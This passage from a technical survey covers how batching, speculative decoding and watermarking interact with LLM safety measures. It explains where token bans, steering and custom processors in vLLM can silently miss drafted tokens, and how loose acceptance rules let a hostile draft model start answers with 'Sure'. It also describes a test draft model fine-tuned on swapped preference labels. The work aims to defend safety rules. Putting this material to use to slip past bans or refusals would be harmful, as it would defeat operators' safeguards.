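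Kadadekar also tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch, using five mixes of requests in batches of eight. The study found no overall effect, but it could detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the initial study, so it would have missed a realistic effect. Kadadekar was also able to confirm for only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. Of the 31 flips that occurred, 28 were in the unsafe direction, whereas flips in the 15-model study were more often in the safe direction. Gond and colleagues' account of rounding gives no reason to expect the content of the other requests to matter, and 31 flips are too few to overturn it.

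In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause directly by taking 55 cases that had appeared to flip in the initial study and rerunning them on an Nvidia H100 GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 flipped again, all of them safety prompts. With batch-invariant kernels, none of the 55 flipped and none of the text changed. This is strong evidence that rounding caused the flips on this engine and these three small models. The test doesn't measure how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose the cases for their instability.

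Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels used in production, but only after testing quantization, which had much larger effects in related studies. For batching, tracking which row belongs to which request deserves more attention than rounding. Zhang and colleagues' row-keying fault changed more than half of all decisions in a stress test, whereas rounding changed roughly one refusal label in 600 in Kadadekar's corrected estimate.

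### What batch invariance costs

Kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size can remove the rounding differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab published such kernels in September 2025 and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model. The overhead was about 61.5%, which SGLang's developers later reduced to about 34% by combining the kernels with CUDA graphs.

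Fixed-order kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work, and they slow every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, borrows its structure from speculative decoding:

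1. The engine generates a run of tokens, typically 32 to 64, with the normal fast kernels.
2. The same model processes those tokens again in one pass of a fixed size, so the order of addition never changes.
3. If the two passes agree, the engine releases the tokens. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first difference and the checking pass's own choice at that point, then continues from there.
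4. The engine replaces the KV cache entries from the fast pass with those from the checking pass, so that small errors don't carry over.

Only requests that ask for reproducible output go through the check. More than half of them never had to discard a token.

MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, reduces the checking further by checking a token only when its lead over the runner-up is below a threshold, because a large lead is unlikely to be reversed. Llama-3.1-8B needed checks on 18.56% of tokens and Qwen2.5-14B on 15.05%, and every answer then matched the reference. Setting the threshold takes trial and error. The largest shift measured in Llama's logits was 0.91, so the $2\varepsilon$ rule suggests a threshold of about 1.8, but some answers still differed at 2.0 and the researchers had to raise it to 4.0. One reasoning model had so many close decisions that it needed checks on about half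 of its tokens, and MarginGate then took longer than checking every token.

Zhao and colleagues control the batch size and leave most kernels unchanged, because most fast kernels treat every row the same way as long as the batch size stays constant. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt by itself, then always runs decode at the maximum batch size, filling empty slots with dummy rows. Engines that use CUDA graphs already do some of this padding, for example by running 31 requests on a graph recorded for 32.

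Detent (Xin and colleagues, November 2026) builds on a different observation, that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and the differences arise when the engine chooses among kernels or adjusts their settings. Detent analyses the code that makes these choices and fixes the few values that depend on the batch. If an input does not meet the conditions for the fixed settings, the engine stops with an error instead of switching to another kernel. The operator has to tune the settings for the expected traffic, because a workload can take about four times as long with settings tuned for a different type.

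| Method | Measured cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24 to 36% lower throughput in offline tests (Gond and colleagues) |
| LLM-42 | About 2% lower throughput when one of 11 requests needs reproducible output (Gond and colleagues) |
| MarginGate | 29% more time for Llama-3.1-8B, 24% for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% for the reasoning model, in batches of eight (Chu and colleagues) |
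| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds for one decode step instead of 19.4; batch-invariant kernels took 88.4 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token; the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times (Xin and colleagues) |

The researchers used different models, GPUs and workloads, so the rows do not give a strict ranking, but they show that the overhead of batch invariance fell considerably during 2026. Operators who rejected it because of the early figures have reason to reconsider.

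Some of these methods are more useful for safety measures than others. LLM-42 and MarginGate make the chosen tokens reproducible, but the activations in the fast pass still depend on the batch, so a probe that reads them can give two different scores for the same text. A probe that keeps a running average also has to undo the updates for any tokens that the engine discards. CoRun and Detent make the activations reproducible too, so they suit probes better.

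Operators could also train the model to make fewer close decisions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the normal training loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ whenever the lead of the top token fell below a margin $m$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_1 - \ell_2)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the shifts they had measured. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, token flips fell by 35%, and the share of answers that changed in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. The model also solved fewer mathematics problems, 33.1% instead of 35.9%. The remaining flips were just as hard to prevent as before, and the benefit did not extend to programming tasks outside the training data. All the trained models had about half a billion parameters or fewer, and none of the tests involved refusals. A safety team would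 therefore have to repeat the experiment with harmful prompts before relying on it.

Batch invariance makes a verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct, since a harmful answer that scores just below the threshold will do so every time. It is perhaps most useful for finding bookkeeping errors. Once rounding differences are gone, a verdict that changes when a request joins a batch probably means that some state has gone to the wrong request. Random draws must also stay with their requests, which is why Zhao and colleagues save the random number generator's state by request rather than by batch position. Even if this mode is too slow for customers, operators can use it to look for mix-ups, then repeat the safety tests with the production kernels to see how much rounding affects the results.

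## Speculative decoding and rules applied to each token

In ordinary decoding, the model computes one row of logits per request at each step. With speculative decoding, it computes one row to check each drafted token and one more for the token that would follow them all. A safety rule that changes logits has to change every one of these rows. If it misses any, the engine can release forbidden tokens even when the procedure for accepting and rejecting drafts works as intended.

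### The acceptance rule

Two groups independently introduced the standard rule in 2023, as Kadadekar notes in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026). At a given position, let $p(x)$ be the probability the target model gives token $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability the draft model gives it.

1. The draft model draws a token $x$ from $q$.
2. The target model accepts $x$ with probability $\min(1,\, p(x)/q(x))$.
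3. If the target rejects $x$, the engine draws a replacement from

$$r(x) = \frac{\max(0,\; p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_y \max(0,\; p(y)-q(y))}.$$

After the draft model proposes several tokens, the engine checks them in order and stops at the first rejection. It discards the later tokens because the draft model chose them to follow the rejected one. If the target model accepts them all, the engine draws one extra "bonus" token from the target's probabilities.

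The draft model proposes some tokens more often than the target would and others less often. Step 2 removes the excess, and step 3 makes up the shortfall. To see that the two balance exactly, start with the chance that the draft proposes $x$ and the target accepts it:

$$q(x)\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big) = \min(p(x),\, q(x)).$$

The chance of a rejection is whatever remains after adding this up over all tokens. Since the probabilities $p(y)$ sum to 1,

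$$1-\sum_y \min(p(y),q(y)) = \sum_y \big(p(y)-\min(p(y),q(y))\big) = \sum_y \max(0,\,p(y)-q(y)).$$

This is the denominator of $r$, so the two cancel when the chance of a rejection is multiplied by $r(x)$. The total probability that the engine outputs $x$ is therefore

$$\min(p(x),q(x)) + \max(0,\,p(x)-q(x)) = p(x).$$

A poor draft model wastes time because the target rejects more of its tokens, but it does not change the output probabilities. The rule also works when the engine drafts by copying phrases from earlier text. Copying proposes one token with certainty, so $q(x)=1$. The target accepts that token with probability $p(x)$, and after a rejection the engine draws from $p$ with that token removed.

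At temperature zero, $p$ puts all its probability on the target's top token, so the target accepts a drafted token only if it is that token.

### A banned token

The proof holds for whatever $p$ the engine uses when it checks the draft. The output therefore complies with a safety rule that has changed $p$ by then, but if the rule is applied anywhere else, the output still follows the original $p$.

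Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and X, to which the target model assigns probabilities $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the draft model assigns $q = (0.4, 0.2, 0.4)$. An operator bans X by setting its logit to minus infinity, which changes the target's probabilities to $p' = (0.625, 0.375, 0)$.

If the ban reaches the verifier, the target always accepts A and B, because $p'$ gives both a higher probability than $q$ does, and it always rejects X. The draft proposes X 40% of the time, and each time the engine has to draw a replacement. These replacements make up the gaps between $q$ and $p'$, adding 0.225 to A's accepted share of 0.4 and 0.175 to B's accepted share of 0.2. The final probabilities are therefore 0.625 for A, 0.375 for B and 0 for X.

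If the verifier does not apply the ban, the target accepts a drafted X with probability $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. X therefore appears in $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ of cases, the same as without a ban.

Banning X only in the draft model does not help either. The draft then proposes A two thirds of the time and B one third, both slightly more often than the target would, so the target rejects 20% of the proposals. X is the only token the draft proposes less often than the target would, so every replacement is an X.

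| Where the ban applies | A | B | X | Drafted tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Draft model only | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Verifier only | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Both | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 96% |

Applying the ban in the verifier is enough for safety, but applying it in the draft model as well recovers the lost speed, because the draft model stops proposing banned tokens that the verifier must reject.

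A ban can also cover only part of the output. Suppose it acts only on the bonus token, the engine drafts three tokens per pass, and $p$ and $q$ are the same at every position. With an 80% chance of accepting each draft, a pass yields on average $1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95$ tokens, of which 0.512 are bonus tokens. The ban therefore covers about one token in six, and X's share of the output falls only from 20% to 16.5%. A tester who tries a few prompts could easily conclude that the ban works but sometimes lets X through. The failure is more obvious at temperature zero, where X appears every time it is the target's top choice at a drafted position.

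Steering has the same requirement, although it acts earlier in the model. Code written for ordinary decoding may add the steering vector only to the last position of each request, because a decode step has only one. In a verification pass, the last position produces the bonus token, so the target would check most of the drafted tokens without steering.

### Rules that depend on earlier output

Banning a phrase is harder than banning a single token. Suppose an operator wants to keep the code name "Project Falcon" out of all answers, and each word is one token. The rule has to ban "Falcon" only when it comes directly after "Project". Suppose also that the answer so far is "We call it", and the draft model proposes "Project Falcon internally".

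| Drafted token | Text before it | What the rule should do |
|---|---|---|
| Project | We call it | Nothing |
| Falcon | We call it Project | Ban "Falcon" |
| internally | We call it Project Falcon | Nothing, because the engine will discard this row |

Each row needs its own history, which is the confirmed output plus the tokens drafted before that position. If the code uses only the confirmed output, "We call it", for all three rows, it never finds "Project" at the end and lets "Falcon" through. By the next pass, the code name is already in the answer. The same code would catch the phrase if "Project" were the last token of one pass and "Falcon" the first of the next, so whether it fails would depend on the draft length and the acceptance rate.

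The opposite mistake is to update a rule's memory for every drafted token and not undo the update when a token is rejected. If the target replaces "Project" with "something", the memory still ends in "Project", which the user never received. The rule could then ban a harmless "falcon" in an answer about birds. A probe's running average can also be wrong if it still includes rejected tokens.

Rules that count tokens can be applied to drafted tokens with simple arithmetic. vLLM enforces a minimum answer length by blocking the end-of-text token until the answer is long enough. If the minimum is ten tokens and the answer has eight, the code subtracts to find that a pass with five drafted tokens needs the block only in its first two rows. An operator may also restrict the answer to a grammar. If the grammar permits only the end-of-text token before the minimum is reached, the same code lifts the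 block, because otherwise no token would be legal.

The shortcut does not work for grammars, because the permitted tokens depend on everything written so far. The developer who made vLLM's grammar feature work with speculative decoding had the engine send a separate mask of permitted tokens for each drafted position. With that fix, every answer in the developer's benchmark followed its grammar.

### What vLLM applies at drafted positions

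vLLM calls the component that accepts and rejects drafts its rejection sampler. In version 0.14 of vLLM, the rejection sampler first separates each request's bonus row from the rows for drafted tokens. The bonus row goes through the full sampler, the same code as in ordinary decoding. The drafted rows take a shorter path that applies three kinds of rule: penalties for repeating tokens, masks that permit only listed tokens, and banned words. The engine then applies the temperature and the usual limits on how many likely tokens to consider, and uses the resulting probabilities as $p$.

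For penalties and banned words, the code builds a separate history for each drafted token, as needed in the "Project Falcon" example. It starts with the confirmed output and adds the drafted tokens one at a time. A banned phrase therefore stays banned even when the draft model proposes all of it in one pass.

This improved on version 0.11.1, in which vLLM treated any request with a repetition penalty as incompatible with speculative decoding. But the shorter path in version 0.14 still did not implement several rules that the full sampler supports. These included logit bias, which adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens; min-p, which removes tokens much less likely than the top one; minimum length; and custom logits processors.

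By version 0.23, vLLM had added minimum length to the shorter path, along with a "thinking budget" that caps the number of reasoning tokens.

| Rule | Drafted positions in version 0.14 | Drafted positions in version 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalties, permitted-token masks, banned words | Applied | Applied |
| Minimum length | No code for it | Applied |
| Thinking budget | No code for it | Applied |
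| Logit bias, min-p | No code for it | Engine refuses the request |
| Custom logits processors | No code for them | No code for them |

The refusal in the fourth row is an explicit error. In version 0.23, vLLM rejected any request that set a logit bias or min-p while speculative decoding was on, and the current version does the same. This matters for safety because logit bias is a common way to ban a token. The interface accepts values down to −100, which is usually low enough to keep a token from ever appearing. An operator who relies on this method can see from the error that the ban is not in effect, and can switch to the banned-words list, which the engine does enforce at drafted positions. Telephone engineers would call this avoidance, because the two features never run together.

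Custom processors deserve more caution, because an operator's own safety rule would probably be one. Of the active processors that can change the top choice, the code in version 0.23 runs only the built-in minimum-length processor and skips the rest without a message. A custom ban that reached this code would apply only to bonus tokens, like the ban that covered one token in six. Whether it could reach this code depends on the engine's start-up checks, so anyone running a version from this period should confirm that the engine will not start with both a custom processor and speculative decoding.

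Comments in the code can also be wrong. In version 0.23, the comment at the top of the rejection sampler still listed top-k and top-p limits as unsupported at drafted positions in speculative decoding, although a function in the same file applies both.

vLLM's developers have since redesigned this part of the engine, and vLLM's *Model Runner V2* lists better compatibility with speculative decoding among the benefits of mapping rows to requests. The guide to the new interface for custom processors warns that under speculative decoding, "a request owns one row per draft token", as vLLM puts it. A custom processor can therefore act on drafted tokens, provided that its author wrote it to do so.

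A processor written to assume one row per request could edit the wrong rows. If two requests have three rows each, it would edit row 0 for the first request and row 1 for the second, but both rows belong to the first request. The second user's ban would then be applied to the first user's request, leaving the second user's request without one.

vLLM's example for the new interface, a processor that penalizes repeated passages and does not support speculative decoding, guards against this in two places. At start-up, the processor checks the configuration and stops with an error if speculative decoding is on. At each step where a request uses the penalty, it also raises an error if the number of rows differs from the number of requests. The second check takes almost no compute and would catch a mistake in the first. Developers who write safety rules have good reason to copy both checks, because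 the engine leaves this decision to them. The examples for vLLM 0.33.0 still feature the older single-token processor, so operators also need to check which interface their release uses.

### A harmful draft model at temperature zero

Trained refusal needs none of this code, because the target's own training shapes $p$ at every drafted position. But a draft model is usually smaller and may have weaker safety training. Kadadekar, who also ran the batching studies, tested whether the draft model's behavior can carry over into the answers, using vLLM 0.19 at temperature zero.

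The core test used three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, with targets of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Kadadekar compared each target's answers with and without speculative decoding on 953 prompts, which covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Under the strict acceptance rule, 2,592 of 2,859 pairs of answers (90.66%) were byte-for-byte identical. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the other 267 pairs to rounding. The safety label differed in only ten of them. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the three targets refused 79%, 97% and 98% of prompts both with and without speculative decoding.

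Kadadekar then built a deliberately bad draft model from Llama-3.2-1B. Kadadekar fine-tuned it on 12,800 pairs of answers ranked by human raters, with the labels swapped so that the model learned to prefer the answers the raters had rejected. Its refusal rate on a held-out set of AdvBench prompts fell from 93% to 2%. When this model drafted for an unmodified 3-billion-parameter target, all 4,006 answers were byte-identical to those produced with the normal draft model. A draft model compressed to 4 bits also left every answer unchanged.

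This result follows from the acceptance rule, as Kadadekar acknowledges. At temperature zero, the target model accepts only its own top choice, whatever the draft model proposes. The experiment is still a useful test of the software, because a shortcut or bug in the verification code could have let harmful tokens through.

Switching speculation on changed 9% of answers, but replacing the draft model with a hostile one changed none. This is probably because rounding depends on the size of the forward pass, which changes when speculation is turned on but not when the draft model is replaced. In a repeat of the experiment, it would also help to record the share of drafted tokens that the target accepts. If that share does not fall with the hostile draft model, the engine may still be running the original one.

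The statistical comparison is less sensitive than the byte comparison. For each pair of models, the test could reliably detect only changes of at least about 7 to 8 percentage points. Two of the three targets also refused nearly every AdvBench prompt, which left little room to see an improvement. Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter target with an 8-billion-parameter draft model. The target refused 83.9% of 700 AdvBench requests, but there was no run without speculative decoding for comparison.

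Kadadekar lists several conditions as untested, including temperatures above zero, other engines and model families, multi-turn conversations, agents, and newer drafting methods such as EAGLE and Medusa, which can propose a tree of alternative continuations. The proof that the strict rule preserves trained refusal still holds at higher temperatures. Testing is harder there because answers vary between attempts, so the tester has to compare refusal rates instead of bytes.

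The study also used no added interventions, such as banned words, custom processors, probes or steering vectors. An engine that ignored every word ban at drafted positions would have received the same perfect score on the hostile-draft test. The result is good evidence that speculative decoding preserves trained refusal at temperature zero, but operators need a separate test for each rule they have added.

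### Looser acceptance rules

Some engines offer rules that accept more drafted tokens to increase speed, but these rules no longer guarantee the target model's exact output distribution. Kadadekar tested one called typical acceptance and found that two to four safety or capability labels out of 953 changed in each pair of models, in no consistent direction. However, the test ran at temperature zero, where typical acceptance, like the exact rule, accepts almost only the target's top choice, so the result provides little evidence about other settings.

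The risk is easy to calculate. Suppose a rule accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability $a(x)$. The engine then outputs $x$ with probability at least $q(x)\,a(x)$, so whenever

$$a(x) > \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

$x$ appears more often than the target's own probabilities allow.

Suppose a looser rule accepts any drafted token to which the target model assigns a probability of at least 10%. In response to a harmful request, the target would begin with "I", the start of a refusal, 80% of the time and with "Sure" 20% of the time. A hostile draft model proposes "Sure" 95% of the time. The strict rule reduces this to 20%. The looser rule accepts every proposal because both tokens meet the 10% threshold, so the answer starts with "Sure" 95% of the time. Since refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens, the target would probably then comply.

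A hard ban is more reliable than trained refusal under this kind of rule. If the ban is applied in the verifier, the banned token has probability zero there and fails any threshold above zero. Refusal training usually makes unwanted tokens unlikely rather than impossible, so looser acceptance lets the draft model weaken its effect. An operator who uses such a rule at ordinary temperatures should therefore test the draft model's safety training as well as the target's.

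The vLLM 0.23 code also contains a "synthetic" mode, evidently meant for measuring speed, which takes its acceptance rates from the operator's settings. If acceptance no longer depends on $p$, a rule that works by changing $p$ cannot affect which draft tokens are accepted, so this mode is unsuitable for a public service.

### A draft model that makes the target safer

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, by Wang and colleagues, deliberately departs from the large target model's probabilities. Its draft model is a small model trained to stop a harmful answer even after the answer has begun, which most large models do poorly. The engine combines the two models' probabilities into a composite distribution and checks drafted tokens against that distribution.

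Wang and colleagues first tried a fixed combination, with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) as the safety model for Llama-2-13B. They measured usefulness on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and safety with an attack that supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. No single setting served both purposes, because a strong influence from TinyLlama badly hurt arithmetic and a weak one didn't stop the attack.

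They therefore vary the combination according to how well the two models agree. The engine divides the output into bins of $b$ tokens and computes a match ratio for each bin:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n \,\in\, \text{bin } i} I(n),$$

where $I(n)$ is 1 if the small model drafted token $n$ and the composite distribution accepted it, and 0 otherwise. With bins of seven tokens, six accepted drafts give a ratio of 0.86 and two give 0.29. On ordinary questions both models tend to answer, so the ratio stays high. Under attack, the large model tends to comply while the small one tries to refuse, and the ratio drops. The gap was clearest near the start of the answer.

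The ratio determines which of two schemes supplies the candidate tokens:

- **Intersection**, for a high ratio, uses tokens that rank near the top in both models. If none of the large model's favourite few tokens is among them, the engine uses the large model's own list, so that the weaker model does not spoil a good answer.
- **Union**, for a low ratio, uses the top tokens of either model. A refusal such as "I cannot" then stays available even if the large model ranks it far down.

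The two models' predictions also become more alike as an answer gets longer, because both models continue the same text. If the scheme stays the same, the method therefore adjusts its threshold and the small model's influence over time.

Wang and colleagues report that the method gave the large model the desired resistance, kept it helpful on harmless questions and ran faster than normal decoding. For Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training, the method protected better than fine-tuning the large model directly. Because the engine computes the ratio only at the end of each bin, it can't switch schemes until it has generated several tokens, which is one reason the small model has to be able to recover from a bad start.

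Speculative decoding is part of the safety measure in this design, so optimizations can break that measure in new ways. Kadadekar's conclusion that the choice of draft model affects only speed no longer applies. Switching to a faster draft model without the special training would remove the protection. Training the draft model to imitate the large one would raise the acceptance rate, which is normally the aim, but the two would then also agree on harmful requests, which would remove the warning sign.

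Other rules can also change the match ratio. In the example with tokens A, B and X, banning X only in the verifier lowered the acceptance rate from 80% to 60%. A ban on common tokens could likewise lower the match ratio in a harmless conversation and make the engine more likely to use the union scheme, which gives the small model more influence over the output and may make the answers worse. An operator who combines token bans with this switching method should apply the bans to both models, then remeasure the match ratio on ordinary traffic before choosing the threshold.

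## Why watermarks and speculative decoding compete

When a word ban misses drafted tokens, developers can fix the code, but no code fix can fully resolve the conflict between some watermarks and speculative decoding. In *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, Hu and Huang (2024) proved that an engine cannot always keep both the full strength of the watermark and the full speed of speculative decoding. Later researchers got around this limit by changing the assumptions behind it.

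The conflict has mattered more since August 2026, when EU rules began requiring AI providers to mark generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text, a watermark Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic expects a negligible effect on speed but does not mention speculative decoding in the announcement.

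### A pattern in the random draw

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the Gumbel watermark, which replaces the random draw of each token with a calculation. From a secret key and the last few tokens, the engine computes a number $U(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every token $x$ in the vocabulary. Without the key, these numbers look random. The engine then outputs the token with the highest value of

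$$U(x)^{1/p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for that token. The exponent puts unlikely tokens at a disadvantage, because they need a number very close to 1 to win.

Take the earlier example with tokens A, B and X and target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the keyed numbers are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, the scores are 0.16, 0.18 and 0.00001, so the engine outputs B. With other keyed numbers it would output A or X. Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. Researchers call such a watermark unbiased. In symbols,

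$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta[p_\zeta(x)] = p(x),$$

where $\zeta$ stands for the keyed numbers and $p_\zeta(x)$ is the probability of token $x$ once those numbers are fixed. Here $p_\zeta$ is 1 for B and 0 for the other two.

To test a text, someone with the key recomputes $U$ for each token and adds up $-\ln(1-U)$. Ordinary text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because winning tokens tend to have high values of $U$, and in this example it would average about 1.8. When the model is certain of the next token, the key doesn't affect the choice, so the token provides no evidence of a watermark. Anthropic therefore expects a weaker watermark in code and factual passages.

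SynthID-Text instead chooses each token by a tournament. The engine draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and pairs them off, and the tokens' keyed bits decide which token in each pair advances. This method is also unbiased.

### How drafting disturbs the pattern

The acceptance rule in speculative decoding preserves the target model's probabilities $p$, but this does not protect an unbiased watermark. Such a watermark leaves $p$ unchanged on average and consists of the link between the key and the chosen token. The engine can break that link while still producing tokens with the right probabilities.

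An engineer could try the remedy that works for banned words and give the verifier the watermarked probabilities. With the keyed numbers above, the target would then accept only B. If the draft model keeps its probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and draws without the key, it would match the target's choice only 34% of the time, averaged over keys, instead of the usual 80%, so most of the speed-up would disappear.

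Hu and Huang's full-strength design gives both models the same keyed numbers, so they usually favour the same token and the acceptance rate rises to 78.5%. The remaining gap comes from cases like the one above. In that example, the draft's scores for A, B and X are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.003, so it proposes A, but the target picks B. The ordinary acceptance rule would accept A because the target gives it a higher probability than the draft does, but the watermark requires B.

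In the full-speed design, the draft model also picks its token with the key, but the ordinary acceptance test stays in place. The acceptance rate returns to 80%. But the test uses a fresh random number that the detector cannot reconstruct, and the engine draws replacements for rejected tokens without the key. These random choices weaken the link between the key and the text.

### The impossibility result

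The theorem compares sampling efficiency with watermark strength. Sampling efficiency is the expected acceptance rate for a drafted token. Its maximum is $\sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$, where $q$ is the draft model's distribution. Watermark strength counts as preserved only if the output follows $p_\zeta$ exactly, as it would without speculative decoding.

Hu and Huang proved that no scheme can preserve watermark strength and reach maximum efficiency for every pair of distributions $p$ and $q$. They assumed that the watermark is unbiased, that the vocabulary has more than two tokens, and that each model's watermark depends only on the key and that model's own probabilities.

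The reason can be seen by supposing that a scheme did achieve both:

1. For a given key, the engine can accept at most $\sum_x \min(p_\zeta(x), q_\zeta(x))$ of the drafts. The average over keys reaches the maximum only if the model that gives a token the lower probability still does so after watermarking, whatever the key. If the target gives A at least as much probability as the draft does, for example, every key that makes the draft pick A must also make the target pick A.
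2. If both models give a token the same probability, its watermarked probability must therefore be the same in both, however they divide the rest among other tokens. A token's watermarked probability can then depend only on the key and its own original probability.
3. Now move some probability from B to X and leave A alone. A's watermarked probability cannot change, so X must gain exactly what B loses. This has to hold for every starting point and every pair of tokens, which forces watermarked probabilities to change in proportion to the original ones. For an unbiased scheme, the only possibility is $p_\zeta(x) = p(x)$, and then there is no watermark.

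With two tokens, any probability that one loses goes to the other, so step 3 imposes no restriction. In that case, a scheme can achieve both goals by choosing the first token whenever a keyed number falls below that token's probability.

The theorem guarantees a loss for some pairs of distributions but does not give its size. In the three-token example, the full-strength design lowers acceptance by only 1.5 percentage points.

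### Measuring strength on a scale

A yes-or-no definition treats a slightly weakened watermark like a missing one. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, replaced it with a scale. They define strength as

$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta\Big[\sum_x p_\zeta(x)\log\frac{p_\zeta(x)}{p(x)}\Big] = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_\zeta[H(p_\zeta)],$$

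where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Strength is therefore the amount of uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows the key. It reaches its maximum, $H(p)$, when the key determines the token completely.

In the three-token example, $H(p)$ is 1.49 bits. Under the full-speed design, the draft proposes X 40% of the time, and when it does, the unkeyed choices that follow leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty. The strength is therefore $1.49 - 0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.89$ bits per token. An ideal detector with access to the models' probabilities would need roughly 23 such tokens for a false-alarm rate of one in a million, compared with 13 at full strength. Real detectors need much more text because they lack these probabilities and most tokens are more predictable than those in the example.

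He and colleagues used this measure to draw trade-off curves showing the greatest watermark strength achievable at each acceptance rate. Designers can move along a curve by mixing watermarked and ordinary probabilities in different proportions. In simulations with ten tokens, Google DeepMind's published design, which uses a key to draw replacement tokens as well, produced a stronger watermark than Hu and Huang's at the same acceptance rate, but neither design reached the maximum for both strength and acceptance rate.

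### A keyed acceptance test

He and colleagues then removed the last source of unkeyed randomness:

1. The draft model picks a token using one set of keyed numbers.
2. The engine computes another number $u$ from the key and accepts the token if $u < \min(1, p(x)/q(x))$.
3. After a rejection, the engine uses a further set of keyed numbers to pick the replacement.

Since $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the acceptance rate stays at its maximum. The key and the two models' probabilities now determine every token, so watermark strength on the new scale is also at its maximum.

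| Design | Drafted tokens accepted | Strength in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength (Hu and Huang) | 78.5% | 1.49 |
| Full speed (Hu and Huang) | 80% | 0.89 |
| Full speed with keyed replacements (Google DeepMind) | 80% | 1.09 |
| Keyed acceptance (He and colleagues) | 80% | 1.49 |

These figures are for the three-token example with the Gumbel watermark. He et al. also tested the method on real models, including a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a small draft model. With four drafted tokens per pass, the engine produced 2.10 tokens per pass with or without the Gumbel watermark. The extra calculations raised the time per token from 15.6 milliseconds for speculative decoding without a watermark to 18.0, which was still faster than the 22.1 for the watermark without speculative decoding.

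Maximum watermark strength does not guarantee the best detection. A detector has only the finished text, so it cannot determine whether a token came from the draft or was a replacement. Each source has its own keyed number for that token, and only the number from the actual source carries evidence of the watermark. The detector can recompute $u$, and a low value suggests that the target accepted the draft, but the exact cutoff depends on probabilities the detector lacks. He et al. estimated a cutoff from sample texts for the Gumbel watermark and trained a small neural network for SynthID. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, both detectors caught more watermarked texts than the earlier method, which relied on the average acceptance rate. Once texts reached 200 tokens, both performed nearly as well as a detector given the true source of each token.

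### Several drafts at once

*Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict requirement that the output match the target model's watermarked choice. It raises the acceptance rate by letting the draft model propose several candidate tokens at each position.

A Poisson process models events that happen at random times. Here, each token can be pictured as having a bell, with the key fixing when it rings. Each model speeds up the bells in proportion to the probabilities it gives their tokens. The target outputs the token whose bell rings first on its schedule, and the draft model proposes the tokens from the first few rings on its own schedule. The engine can continue as long as the target's token is among the proposals. In the three-token example, a single proposal matches the target's token 78.5% of the time, as in the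 full-strength design, and two proposals include it 94% of the time.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on news summaries, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model and a half-billion-parameter model drafting up to four tokens at a time. They measured evidence of a watermark as the average negative logarithm of the p-value per token, where the p-value is the chance that unwatermarked text would score as high.

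| Method | Tokens per pass | Tokens per second | Evidence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark without speculation | 1.00 | 33.4 | 0.048 |
| Speculation without watermark | 2.51 | 23.2 | 0.002 |
| Full strength | 2.43 | 13.6 | 0.048 |
| Full speed | 2.53 | 12.6 | 0.014 |
| Keyed acceptance | 2.50 | 13.5 | 0.029 |
| Poisson method, one draft | 2.45 | 23.1 | 0.050 |
| Poisson method, eight drafts | 3.41 | 29.1 | 0.051 |

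With one draft, the Poisson method accepts about as many tokens as the full-strength design and provides about as much evidence, as expected, because Liu and colleagues show that it reduces to the Gumbel draw in this case. Its advantage in tokens per second therefore probably comes from a more efficient implementation. Keyed acceptance provides only about 60% of the full evidence, although in theory it has maximum strength. Liu and colleagues ran this rival method in their own software, so the figure may understate what a carefully tuned detector could achieve.

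Tokens per pass can also be a poor guide to actual speed. In this test, every form of speculative decoding was slower than generating one token at a time. With another target, Vicuna-7B, increasing the number of drafts from two to eight raised tokens per pass from 2.42 to 2.90 but cut tokens per second from 52 to 41. Extra drafts give the target more tokens to check, which would probably slow generation even more on a busy server.

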